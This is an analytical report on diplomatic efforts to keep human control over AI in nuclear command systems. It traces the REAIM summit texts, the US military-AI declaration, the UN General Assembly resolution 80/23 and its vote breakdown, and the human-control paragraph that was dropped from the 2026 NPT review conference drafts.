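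The three countries had a chance to fill this gap at the Shenzhen meetings. After seeing Xi alone, Trump met Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Their joint declaration, printed in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), repeats the sentence of 1985 and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration has no timetable and does not mention AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers. Such a mechanism could carry warnings about computer errors to Russia as well.

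Another part of the declaration gives reason to doubt that small and large forums will support each other. The three leaders declared that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction and stressed the immunity of state officials. None of their countries belongs to the court, which has issued an arrest warrant for Putin, and the more than 120 states that do belong had no say in the text. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told The Korea Times that this challenge to international courts was the most interesting part of the declaration. Great powers could make similar joint demands to limit a UN process on AI in NC3.

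The promised dialogue on nuclear risks could still address human control of nuclear weapons. The United States and China have accepted the principle since 2024, so Russia would be the only one of the three governments making a new commitment. The dialogue would also produce Russia's first written position on the issue.

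## Summits and UN talks on military AI

Russia has also been missing from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Dutch and South Korean governments, which started the series, excluded it in 2023 and 2024 because it had invaded Ukraine. The summits and the parallel UN talks cover all military AI, from payroll software to target selection, and spend little time on nuclear command. Since 2023, diplomats have included one sentence about nuclear command in some of their texts but not in others.

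### The American declaration loses its nuclear clause

On 16 February 2023, during the first REAIM summit in The Hague, the US State Department published a Political Declaration on the military use of AI. It contained twelve legally non-binding practices that the department wanted other governments to endorse. One extended the P3's 2022 formula to all states, saying they "should maintain human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions and the critical actions around them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023) reported that a senior official presented this clause to reporters as a central part of the declaration and hoped for support from Asia and Latin America as well as NATO.

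Eight months later, the United States had still not announced any endorsers, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law. That autumn, Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, was still promoting the nuclear clause. In remarks quoted in VOA's *The Road to Responsible AI in the Military Arena*, she argued that countries without nuclear weapons should adopt it too, because a norm grows stronger as more countries accept it.

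On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that just over 30 states had endorsed the revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The United States had dropped the nuclear clause, and none of the final version's ten measures mentions nuclear weapons. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) compares the two versions and finds that most of the other changes came from negotiation over single words, such as replacing "deliberate" steps against bias with "proactive" ones.

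Su and colleagues note that the official explanation, that the subject needed "much more discussion", came from Jenkins's remarks at the launch event that November. Depp attributes the other reason, a fear of legitimising nuclear weapons, to many of the signatories. Both accounts are probably true, since an official launching a declaration has little reason to publicise its supporters' objections. The United States had wanted non-nuclear-weapon states to strengthen the norm by endorsing it, but then dropped the norm to get their endorsements. The declaration had 58 endorsers by November 2024, though nobody can say how many would have declined to endorse it with the clause included.

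The revised declaration still covers much of the software that could influence a nuclear decision. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) explains that it applies to decision-support systems and to programs that combine surveillance data. Steene and Jenks both worked at the Pentagon, and Steene had helped to develop the declaration. On their reading, an endorsing state that put AI into a missile-warning centre should test it rigorously, train its operators to resist automation bias and be able to switch it off. But none of the declaration's measures requires a person to make the launch decision.

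Two analysts wanted the nuclear powers to commit to the clause separately. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, thought this could be "an easy win" because the P3 already followed the principle. Depp recommended using the P5 process and suggested that, if China and Russia refused, the P3 take their own statement to the other NPT members. By June 2024, the P5 had failed to agree on even a general declaration.

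### Seoul restores the sentence and A Coruña omits it

The Hague summit also produced its own text, the Call to Action, which was endorsed by 57 governments, including China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not India or Israel. The Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, had opened the meeting by wondering how nuclear escalation would develop once technology could decide faster than people can think. The Call to Action did not address this. Its endorsers promised only in general terms that humans would remain responsible for military decisions involving AI.

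South Korea hosted the next summit in September 2024, and 96 governments sent representatives, according to Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*. The summit's Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) restored the P3's formula and added the qualification "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". More than 60 states endorsed it, slightly more than had endorsed the American declaration, which had no nuclear clause. The qualification probably helped, because governments worried about legitimising nuclear weapons could point to it. It may also have helped that the text came from a summit rather than a nuclear-armed state.

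The commitment had become weaker, though.

| Text | Endorsers | On human control of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| P3 working paper, July 2022 | 3 | "We will maintain" it |
| US declaration, February 2023 | No other state announced | States "should maintain" it |
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Nothing |
| US declaration, November 2023 | 58 by November 2024 | Nothing |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | It is "especially crucial to maintain" it |
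| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 later | Nothing |

The P3 promised to maintain human control over their own nuclear weapons. The Seoul endorsers agreed that human control was crucial but didn't say who had to maintain it, and nearly all of them had no nuclear weapons. Of the four nuclear-armed endorsers, only Pakistan was taking a new position. Six months earlier, Depp had found no Pakistani statement on the subject.

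China attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse the Blueprint. American officials had already complained that China would not promise to keep nuclear decisions under human control, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024). But governments had to accept or reject all 20 of the Blueprint's paragraphs together, so China's refusal does not show what it thought of the sentence on nuclear weapons. Two months later in Lima, Xi affirmed a narrower version of that sentence with Biden. The Seoul summit may have added some pressure, but the United States had been asking China for such a statement since at least May, and the Lima wording draws little on the Blueprint's.

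The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, has 28 paragraphs and does not mention nuclear weapons. The most relevant passage recommends that AI decision-support systems "support, not replace" human judgement, but it makes the right degree of human involvement depend on the context, the task and the operators' fatigue. The document also suggests that governments consider crisis-communication arrangements, which could help after a false alarm.

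The text builds on the principles of the earlier summits, but that is weak evidence that the Seoul sentence still stands. The drafters listed the General Assembly's two resolutions on military AI in general but left out its resolution on AI in nuclear command, which was only two months old. They also took note of a September 2025 report by the summits' expert commission but did not adopt its proposal for a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

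RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) describes this as unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. Their reluctance would explain why the summit avoided a treaty, but not why it dropped a non-binding sentence that France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had accepted in Seoul, since all three also endorsed the new document.

### Why states held back in A Coruña

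Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed the declaration on the final day. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 endorsers, still well below the Seoul total. China, the United States and India are not among them.

Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that, according to delegates who spoke to Reuters, some governments hesitated to sign anything jointly while relations between the United States and Europe were so uncertain. RSIS adds that the summit was held later than planned, after some of the momentum had gone, and amid fears that the United States might annex Greenland. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before.

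The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which all governments might be safer with restrictions but each fears accepting them while its adversaries do not. A voluntary text does little to ease this fear, because a government that signs has no assurance that its rivals will too, and the A Coruña document has no means of checking whether signatories comply.

In its statement at the summit, China supported human control of weapon systems and the UN "playing its due role", but did not explain why it would not sign. According to Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang, whose explanation is summarised in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China found terms such as "responsible use" vague and feared that the rules would lock in the lead of Western countries. Although Afina remarked that the text had become more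 concrete, a text can be too specific for one government and still too vague for another, which is one reason summit organisers find it hard to add detail without losing signatures.

Jin also says the United States refused because it wanted to protect its technological lead. A Chinese newspaper is a poor source for American motives, and the US government had explained its general position at the UN three months earlier.

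### The UN resolutions and the American objection

The Netherlands and South Korea took military AI to the General Assembly in 2024 to involve countries that had not taken part in the summits. Their resolution, 79/239, encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The First Committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against it, the United States voted for it, and China neither opposed it nor abstained.

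A year later the committee approved the follow-up, resolution 80/58, by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States had switched sides and joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against it. According to the Arms Control Association, the US delegation warned of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The resolution's main practical step was a three-day meeting, and it created no such regime. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about where such meetings might lead, because the autonomous weapons talks had also begun as informal discussions and most of their participants now wanted a treaty.

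The change of government in Washington matters more here than any change in the texts. At the Seoul summit, the United States endorsed further discussion of "international normative frameworks" for military AI. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes a shift from multilateral leadership under Biden to a more isolationist approach under Trump. Yet Trump's government has agreed to discuss AI with China, so its objection is partly to large forums rather than to all international agreements on AI.

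The UN resolution gained one vote despite the American switch, but the number of endorsers in A Coruña fell sharply after the United States stayed out. A yes vote in the General Assembly supports more discussion and commits a government to little, while a signature on a REAIM text is a public statement about how a country's own armed forces should behave. Support also depends on the subject. On the same day in November 2025, the same committee gave the nuclear resolution only 115 votes, 51 fewer than the general one.

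The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants spent most of their time on conventional war, including the American software that had helped identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Some warned about AI in nuclear command, and many stressed that humans must decide on nuclear use. Participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information, but reached no consensus. Russia rejected any binding measure. South Korea's ambassador proposed using the following months to prepare next steps for the General Assembly.

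The meeting kept the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems under discussion in a broad forum, but no nuclear-armed state made a commitment. It could not have settled much about early-warning software without the United States present.

### A consensus forum with the military powers inside

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are a useful comparison because Russia and the United States take part. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The talks concern conventional weapons, but negotiators face the same problem of persuading powerful states to limit technology those states want to use.

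Before a week-long conference in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries, including Austria and Mexico, proposed starting formal treaty negotiations. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked the negotiations. On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that others might view it less favourably.

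Campaigners reasonably called the result watered down, but every party accepted it, including the governments whose weapons it might eventually restrict. The A Coruña document is far more detailed, but neither Russia nor the United States supports it. Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus forum, as others did when they banned landmines and cluster munitions through separate conferences. But the states they most want to bind could then stay away, which is also REAIM's problem.

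### Whether voluntary signature removes the veto

One advantage of voluntary signing is that a government that refuses to sign a REAIM document cannot stop others from doing so. South Korea could publish the Seoul sentence without China's permission, and Pakistan could endorse it without waiting for India.

This freedom is most useful where many countries will use the technology. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* argues that middle powers should continue REAIM whether or not China and the United States take part, and use it to train officials and develop common rules. That is sensible advice for drones or battlefield software, which dozens of armed forces will buy. It does not work for NC3, because each of the nine nuclear-armed states can exempt its own systems from a rule by rejecting it. The three that endorsed the A Coruña document hold a small fraction of the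 world's warheads.

Voluntary signature also moves some vetoes to the drafting stage, because a sponsor that wants many endorsers has to remove whatever might put them off before opening the text for signature. The American declaration lost its nuclear clause this way. The objections apparently came from countries that the clause would hardly have affected, and no formal vote recorded which ones. Under a consensus rule, those countries would have had to object openly. Organisers could avoid some of this by letting states sign the nuclear clause separately, so that those who disliked it could still endorse the rest.

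Voluntary forums are also weak because governments lose little by staying away. Russia and the United States have a reason to attend the autonomous weapons talks, because attending lets them block a treaty. The United States sent nobody to the informal exchange in June 2026, which could not make any decisions for it to block.

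## The General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command

A government can weaken a summit or an informal UN meeting by staying away, but this is less effective against a General Assembly resolution, because the majority can adopt the text over any objection and the UN publishes how each state voted. In 2025 Mexico used this procedure to make all UN members take a position on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states explained their votes, so the debate on resolution 80/23 is probably the best public record of what these states accept and reject.

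### How Mexico drafted the text

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025. On 16 October it submitted a draft resolution with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. All six had joined the TPNW, the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland later co-sponsored it. None of the 16 sponsors has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO.

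Mexico's delegate presented the draft to the First Committee on 30 October and stressed that it would cost the UN nothing and create no new process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). This was a sensible precaution, because at the same session Russia and the United States both cited the UN's shortage of money in opposing a proposed group of experts on verifying disarmament.

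By then Mexico had softened the text. Egypt voted for it but regretted that Mexico had given up a considerable part of its ambition (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Egypt also disliked the word "possible" in the title because it considered the risks real. Switzerland also voted yes, citing revisions that it thought had made the text more focused and balanced.

Neither delegation named the passages that Mexico had changed, but several features of the final version look like concessions. States are to share information "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security", and one paragraph mentions AI's potential benefits. The text also doesn't mention the TPNW. The P3 complained about references to that treaty in four other drafts that autumn.

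Other wording in the resolution probably reassured states that want to abolish nuclear weapons. In 2023 the United States dropped a clause on human control from its declaration on military AI, partly because some governments feared the clause would legitimise nuclear weapons. Mexico added the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" to each of the resolution's first three operative paragraphs, which contain its demands and decisions. Zimbabwe could then support the text while insisting that its vote did not authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

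The concessions seem to have helped with countries like Switzerland but did not win over any nuclear-armed state. Egypt complained that the nuclear-weapon states had rebuffed Mexico despite its efforts to find common ground. Similar concessions had worked for Ireland in 1961, when both superpowers already wanted something close to what it proposed.

### What the Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly demanded in the first operative paragraph that humans keep "control and oversight" over NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The 2024 US–China statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the resolution, people would also have to control and oversee the programs that sort radar tracks or route orders to missile crews.

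The word "including" extends the demand further, to systems without AI. The demand therefore covers older rule-based warning software, and applying this paragraph does not require agreement on what AI is.

The Assembly did not define control or oversight, however, and oversight may require less than the human "involvement" in every critical action that the P3 promised. An officer who watches software sort a thousand radar tracks is overseeing it, even without checking any individual track. The Assembly's demand therefore covers more systems than the P3's promise but may require people to do less in each of them. The Observer Research Foundation calls the resolution a cautious move, which is fair except for the verb "demands", a strong word for a body that cannot enforce its resolutions on disarmament.

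The second paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies confirming that people will control any NC3 system with AI, and that no such system will start a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own. It also urges them to put these policies into practice and tell relevant forums how, if their security allows it.

In NPT language, only the P5 are nuclear-weapon states. The P3 had already published a commitment, so the paragraph applies mainly to Russia and to China, whose promise is narrower. If diplomats read the term this way, the paragraph puts no pressure on Israel and North Korea to publish anything, although they had been as silent as Russia. The first paragraph covers nuclear weapons systems in general, so it does not have this gap.

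The third paragraph calls on governments to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures in the UN's disarmament bodies, at meetings of treaty parties and in other multilateral and regional forums. The Assembly chose no particular forum and set no deadline. Switzerland made the fair criticism that the text did not explain concretely how the follow-up should work. The NPT review conference was an obvious place to begin, but it ended in May 2026 without consensus.

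The fourth paragraph put the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for 2026.

### Two existing promises in the preamble

The preamble cites both existing formulas on human control. One paragraph takes note of the 2024 statement by China and the United States and urges "other similar explicit declarations". The next takes note of the broader policy of France and the United Kingdom.

In effect, the Assembly recommended the narrow promise, that humans will decide on a launch, as a model and then demanded a wider one. A government can make only the narrow promise, point to the preamble and claim to have done what the Assembly asked. Mexico may have had little choice but to include the US–China statement, since leaving it out would have ignored the only promise China had made.

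In the second citation, the Assembly attributed the broader commitment only to France and the United Kingdom, which is odd because the United States had joined them in making it in 2022. Someone who read only the resolution would think the United States had promised less than its allies.

An earlier paragraph of the preamble supports the claim that states without nuclear weapons should have a say. It recalls the final document of the Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament, which called on all states to consider proposals for preventing nuclear war. The nuclear powers of the time accepted that document by consensus. The document gives other states a basis for joining the discussion, but not for deciding how warning centres should work.

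### The votes

The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) dates the committee's vote to 31 October 2025, though some reports place it in November. The full Assembly voted on 1 December. Both times, members also voted separately on two paragraphs. The figures show votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Text | First Committee | General Assembly |
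|---|---|---|
| Preamble paragraph on AI's technical faults | 94–8–47 | 104–7–47 |
| Operative paragraph 4, on the 2026 agenda | 101–7–43 | 104–8–44 |
| Whole resolution | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |

Six nuclear-armed states voted against the whole text in committee: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained. Argentina and Burundi also voted no, and the Central African Republic joined them in the Assembly, according to the United Nations.

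Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows that the P3 and Russia between them requested the votes. There was no separate vote on the first operative paragraph, so the objectors never had to vote on human control alone, and it is unknown how many would have accepted it.

The paragraph on technical faults received the least support. It warns that malfunctions, hacking, biased data and AI "hallucinations" (false outputs that look plausible) could contribute to accidental nuclear use. Switzerland abstained on it, arguing that it mixed dangers of AI with dangers of all digital systems and seemed to suggest that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The first objection is right, since intruders can attack any software. The second is less convincing because the paragraph says only that faults "could"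 lead to a nuclear incident, though it does not mention the people who would normally be able to stop a bad output from causing a launch.

The vote on operative paragraph 4 is more relevant to the choice of forum. The paragraph only schedules another discussion, without describing AI's dangers or what governments should do about them. The P3, Russia, Argentina, Burundi and Israel still voted against it. The United States had asked sponsors to stop reintroducing the same nuclear resolutions every year, which may partly explain its vote. But this resolution was new, so the countries that voted against paragraph 4 were opposing the first chance to return to the subject.

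### Why allies under nuclear protection abstained

Of the 44 states that abstained in committee, 31 rely on American nuclear protection: Japan, South Korea and all 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own. Three more were nuclear-armed states. The other ten were Belarus, Bhutan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Fiji, Georgia, the Marshall Islands, Monaco, Mongolia, Serbia and Ukraine. Belarus is under Russian nuclear protection.

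EU countries split exactly by NATO membership. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, the only four outside NATO, all voted yes, while the other EU countries without nuclear weapons abstained. This is strong evidence that nuclear protection influenced the vote, because a general worry about AI policy would hardly have divided the EU this way.

But none of the allies joined their protectors in voting no. The allies' votes on two other nuclear resolutions the same day help explain their position.

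| Resolution | 29 non-nuclear NATO members | France and United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster action on existing disarmament commitments | All voted no | No | No |
| AI in NC3 | All abstained | No | No |
| Meeting on help for victims of nuclear use and testing | All voted yes | No | Abstained |

NATO members opposed a text that challenged the alliance's nuclear policy but supported one on victims that France and the United Kingdom opposed. The resolution on AI in NC3 seems to have fallen between these two cases. The allies had little reason to reject human control, and many had endorsed it at the Seoul summit in 2024. But they also rely on these command systems and may not have wanted to support a demand that the states protecting them rejected.

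The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two REAIM summits, abstained, as did Spain, which hosted the third in February 2026. South Korea also voted against the paragraph on technical faults. These abstentions matter more than most because the three governments are important supporters of broad discussion on military AI.

Japan said it considered the topic important and appreciated Mexico's revisions, but abstained because the text did not balance AI's risks against its opportunities. It also said it wanted to continue the discussion with Mexico. Accordingly, Japan, like Belgium and Canada, abstained on the whole text but voted for operative paragraph 4, to put the subject on the next year's agenda. All three countries had reasons to care about the US position. Canada, for example, helps run a missile-warning command, and the United States is widely believed to keep nuclear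 bombs in Belgium. They still voted differently from the United States on whether to continue the discussion.

Australia was the only ally under American nuclear protection that voted yes. It argued that the resolution signalled a demand for human control and for openness about nuclear policy, though it too wanted the text to cover more of AI's opportunities. It also noted that nuclear-armed states ultimately have to manage these risks, and encouraged Mexico to keep working with them. Its vote shows that an ally could support the resolution while accepting much of the case for small groups.

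### Russia's case for waiting

Russia's delegate gave the fullest argument against the resolution. The delegate said that AI in NC3 was extremely sensitive, should not be separated from wider questions of strategic stability, and should be discussed mainly by states with nuclear weapons. Russia also considered the draft premature, arguing that countries had not agreed on what AI or human control meant, so any commitments would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

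Russia's argument about sensitivity was fairly weak. The Assembly asked governments to publish a general policy, not the design of a warning system, and let them withhold anything that would harm their security. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already published such a policy without revealing much.

Russia's argument about strategic stability was better, because the resolution deals only with NC3, while some of the danger comes from conventional forces that use AI to find missiles and submarines. Still, governments can promise to keep people in control of their own command systems before they agree on missile defence or conventional weapons. Experts from the P5 countries had suggested something similar in 2024.

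Russia was also right that the text defines neither AI nor human control. This hardly matters for AI, because the first operative paragraph applies whether or not AI is used. It matters much more for human control, since a government could claim to comply while doing very little. But the Assembly called for common understandings in the third paragraph, and states could work on a definition as part of that effort. Switzerland made a similar complaint, that the text did not address what human control requires in the nuclear field, but still voted yes.

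Russia's advice to wait for other talks was the weakest part of its case. Russia had voted against both General Assembly resolutions on military AI, including 80/58, which set up the 2026 exchange in Geneva. The P5 process, the obvious forum for a discussion among nuclear powers, had no structured talks on AI. A government can reasonably prefer small groups, but Russia's argument would be stronger if it had tried to start the discussion in one.

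Russia had some reason to think the resolution favoured large forums. Its list of places for further work includes treaty meetings and UN bodies, but not the P5 process or bilateral talks. Mexico could have added these without giving up much. That might not have changed Russia's vote, but it would have made the resolution more useful to governments that want to use both large and small forums.

### Does the resolution ignore AI's benefits?

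The P3 (France, the United Kingdom and the United States) gave a much shorter explanation. In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), they objected that the resolution's text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and repeated their own promise of human control.

The last paragraph of the preamble does say that AI could improve the verification, irreversibility, transparency and accountability of nuclear disarmament, and that governments should fully explore this. It adds that AI applications related to nuclear weapons should help reduce risk. But it does not mention the benefits that militaries usually claim for AI in NC3, such as more accurate warnings, better protection of messages or more time for a leader to think, while two earlier paragraphs describe the dangers in detail. The P3 were therefore right that the text is uneven.

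It is harder to see why this required a no vote. The Assembly did not ask states to remove AI from NC3 or to stop developing it. An air force could use AI to check messages or combine sensor data and still comply, provided people controlled the system. The P3 had already promised almost the same thing. Adding a paragraph praising better early warning would not have changed what the Assembly asked of them.

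Other governments with similar complaints voted differently.

| State | Vote | Wanted more on AI's benefits | Found key concepts unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Switzerland | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | Abstained | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Abstained | Yes | No |
| France, United Kingdom, United States | No | Yes | No |
| Russia | No | No | Yes |

Some states that raised this objection voted yes, others abstained and others voted no, so the objection alone cannot explain much about the votes. The Arms Control Association links the American position to President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. That may be part of the explanation, but it does not account for the positions of France and the United Kingdom, neither of which opposed the broader resolution on military AI.

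They apparently objected less to the General Assembly discussing AI in conventional forces than in nuclear ones, and their votes against operative paragraph 4 support this interpretation. They may have feared that a demand about software would lead to many more demands about how they run their nuclear forces, a concern they could not easily put in an explanation of vote.

The statement was still useful because a change of government often ends old promises. The P3 had first made theirs in 2022, when Biden was president, and Mexico's resolution gave them an occasion to reaffirm it under Trump without having to make a new one. Three days later, the American delegate also referred the committee to the joint explanation. The United States thus confirmed that it still accepted the broader formula, which the preamble had credited only to France and the United Kingdom.

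### China, Pakistan and India

China abstained on the whole resolution and on both separate paragraphs. Supporting the text would have meant endorsing human control over whole NC3 systems, while China's joint promise with the United States covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China probably also disliked the request to publish policies. In opposing a Japanese draft at the same session, it argued that states should choose how open to be about their nuclear forces, because their arsenals and security situations differ. The Assembly had accepted part of that argument by making reports to other forums voluntary.

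Pakistan voted for the paragraph on AI's technical faults but abstained on the rest. It had already endorsed the P3's broader wording in Seoul, so human control is unlikely to have been its main objection. That week, Pakistan objected to other drafts for paying too little attention to the security of states that rely on nuclear deterrence. It may have had the same concern here, especially as its rival India did not support the resolution either.

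India's explanation of its abstention is the most important for judging whether a broad forum can produce new commitments. On 3 November 2025, its delegate told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. India abstained because it thought that AI in NC3 needed more discussion, that it could bring benefits, and that governments understood the concepts involved differently. It also did not want the resolution to stigmatise a whole technology.

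Su and colleagues had found no clear Indian position the month before. India's similar statement in October 2026 repeated a commitment it had already made in response to Mexico's draft. The connection between the resolution and the commitment is unusually direct, because India stated the principle while explaining its vote. Indian officials may have settled the policy earlier, but the vote gave them a reason to announce it.

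India's promise was as narrow as the US–China statement, and it was exactly the kind of declaration the preamble had encouraged. Mexico therefore got part of what it wanted from a government that did not vote for its text. The wider demand in the first paragraph had no visible effect on India's position.

Before the vote, Russia had said little about human control of nuclear weapons. Afterwards it was on record as doubting that "human control" had an agreed meaning, and it could cite that doubt in later talks as a reason not to make a commitment. Although the public debate led India to make a commitment, it may have made one harder to get from Russia.

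### The 2026 session

The subject was on the General Assembly's provisional agenda for the session that began in September 2026. In the First Committee's debates that October, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control over military AI, according to PressAfrik. Pakistan warned that armed forces were already using AI to identify targets and that a lack of human control could worsen existing problems. Supporters of international rules also looked ahead to the next REAIM summit, which Kenya is due to host in Nairobi in April 2027.

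News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India repeated its promise on 19 October. The promise still covered only the decision itself.

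## The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT parties could take up AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) at their review conference, which met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Diplomats from 130 of the treaty's 191 parties took part, including all five nuclear-weapon states, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). The conference adopts its conclusions by consensus, so the governments that had voted against Mexico's resolution had to negotiate a single text with the governments that had written it.

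The two previous conferences, in 2015 and 2022, ended without an agreed text. The president of the 2026 conference, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, tried to avoid a third failure by issuing a full draft early, on 6 May, midway through the second week. In 2022 delegates had waited until the final week for one (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*). Viet's draft contained a paragraph on human control of nuclear weapons. Over the next 15 days Viet narrowed this paragraph, added a reference to the benefits of new technology, and finally removed the whole paragraph.

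### The human-control paragraph, draft by draft

Flatoff and Kimball count five drafts, and the dated texts support this, with a "zero draft" and four revisions. Viet spoke of "four versions", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), but was probably counting only the revisions. Some accounts call the last revision CRP.4 instead of Rev. 4.

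The fullest record of the early wording is *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an unofficial comparison of the zero draft and Rev. 1 that an unnamed user posted online. A second comparison with the same title covers Rev. 2. The key phrases in both comparisons match the fragments that the United Nations and independent observers quoted.

| Draft | Date | Human control | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
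| Zero draft | 6 May | Over "nuclear weapons at all times" | Risks of emerging technologies; AI not named |
| Rev. 1 | 13 May | Over "decisions to employ nuclear weapons" | Risks, "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Rev. 2 | 17 May | Over the same decisions, now "full and effective" | Risks of AI, and benefits of emerging technologies for disarmament |
| Rev. 3 | 21 May | Nothing | "Risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, as a topic for discussion |
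| Rev. 4 | 22 May | Nothing | As in Rev. 3 |

The zero draft had the widest wording, because control over "nuclear weapons" could include the systems that warn of an attack and transmit orders, although Viet did not say so explicitly. The paragraph also asked the parties to work towards measures against the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces and against interference with command and control.

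The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that many states supported this language. Several thought it did too little about AI in NC3, and several wanted it to say that humans must always control decisions on nuclear use. Viet accepted both suggestions in Rev. 1, but perhaps not as their sponsors had hoped, because he replaced the broader wording with a reference to use decisions instead of adding one to it. The new phrase, "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons", combined the P3's vocabulary with roughly the scope of the Biden–Xi statement.

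In Rev. 2 Viet added the aim of maximising the benefits of emerging technologies for disarmament and non-proliferation. This partly addressed the complaint by the P3, Japan and others about Mexico's resolution. He also cut the two examples of danger, which contained the paragraph's only mention of command and control. The conference was now considering a much weaker text than the one the General Assembly had adopted in December.

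Rev. 3 appeared early on 21 May without the paragraph. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) compared it with Rev. 2 the same day and found only a reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies", in a list of possible topics for reducing risk. The rest of the list was weaker too. In Rev. 2, Viet had called on the five nuclear-weapon states to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, such as keeping their forces at the lowest feasible level of alert. In Rev. 3, he asked them only to "explore voluntary measures". This change also affects NC3, because a state whose missiles are not ready to fire within minutes has less need for software that judges a warning in seconds.

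### Who objected

*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of the human-control language. Cambodia added that no government could delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. South Korea's support is the most interesting because the country relies on American nuclear protection and had abstained on Mexico's resolution. Russia objected that the reference to human control was unnecessary.

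Observers disagree about whether Russia was the only state to object. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, writes that it was, though he dates the deletion to the final draft, a day after it happened. Sethi and Samudra also name only Russia, but they interpret the deletion as a sign that the nuclear-armed states together want to keep human control as a bargaining chip for later negotiations. Elbahtimy refers to reluctant "states" without naming any.

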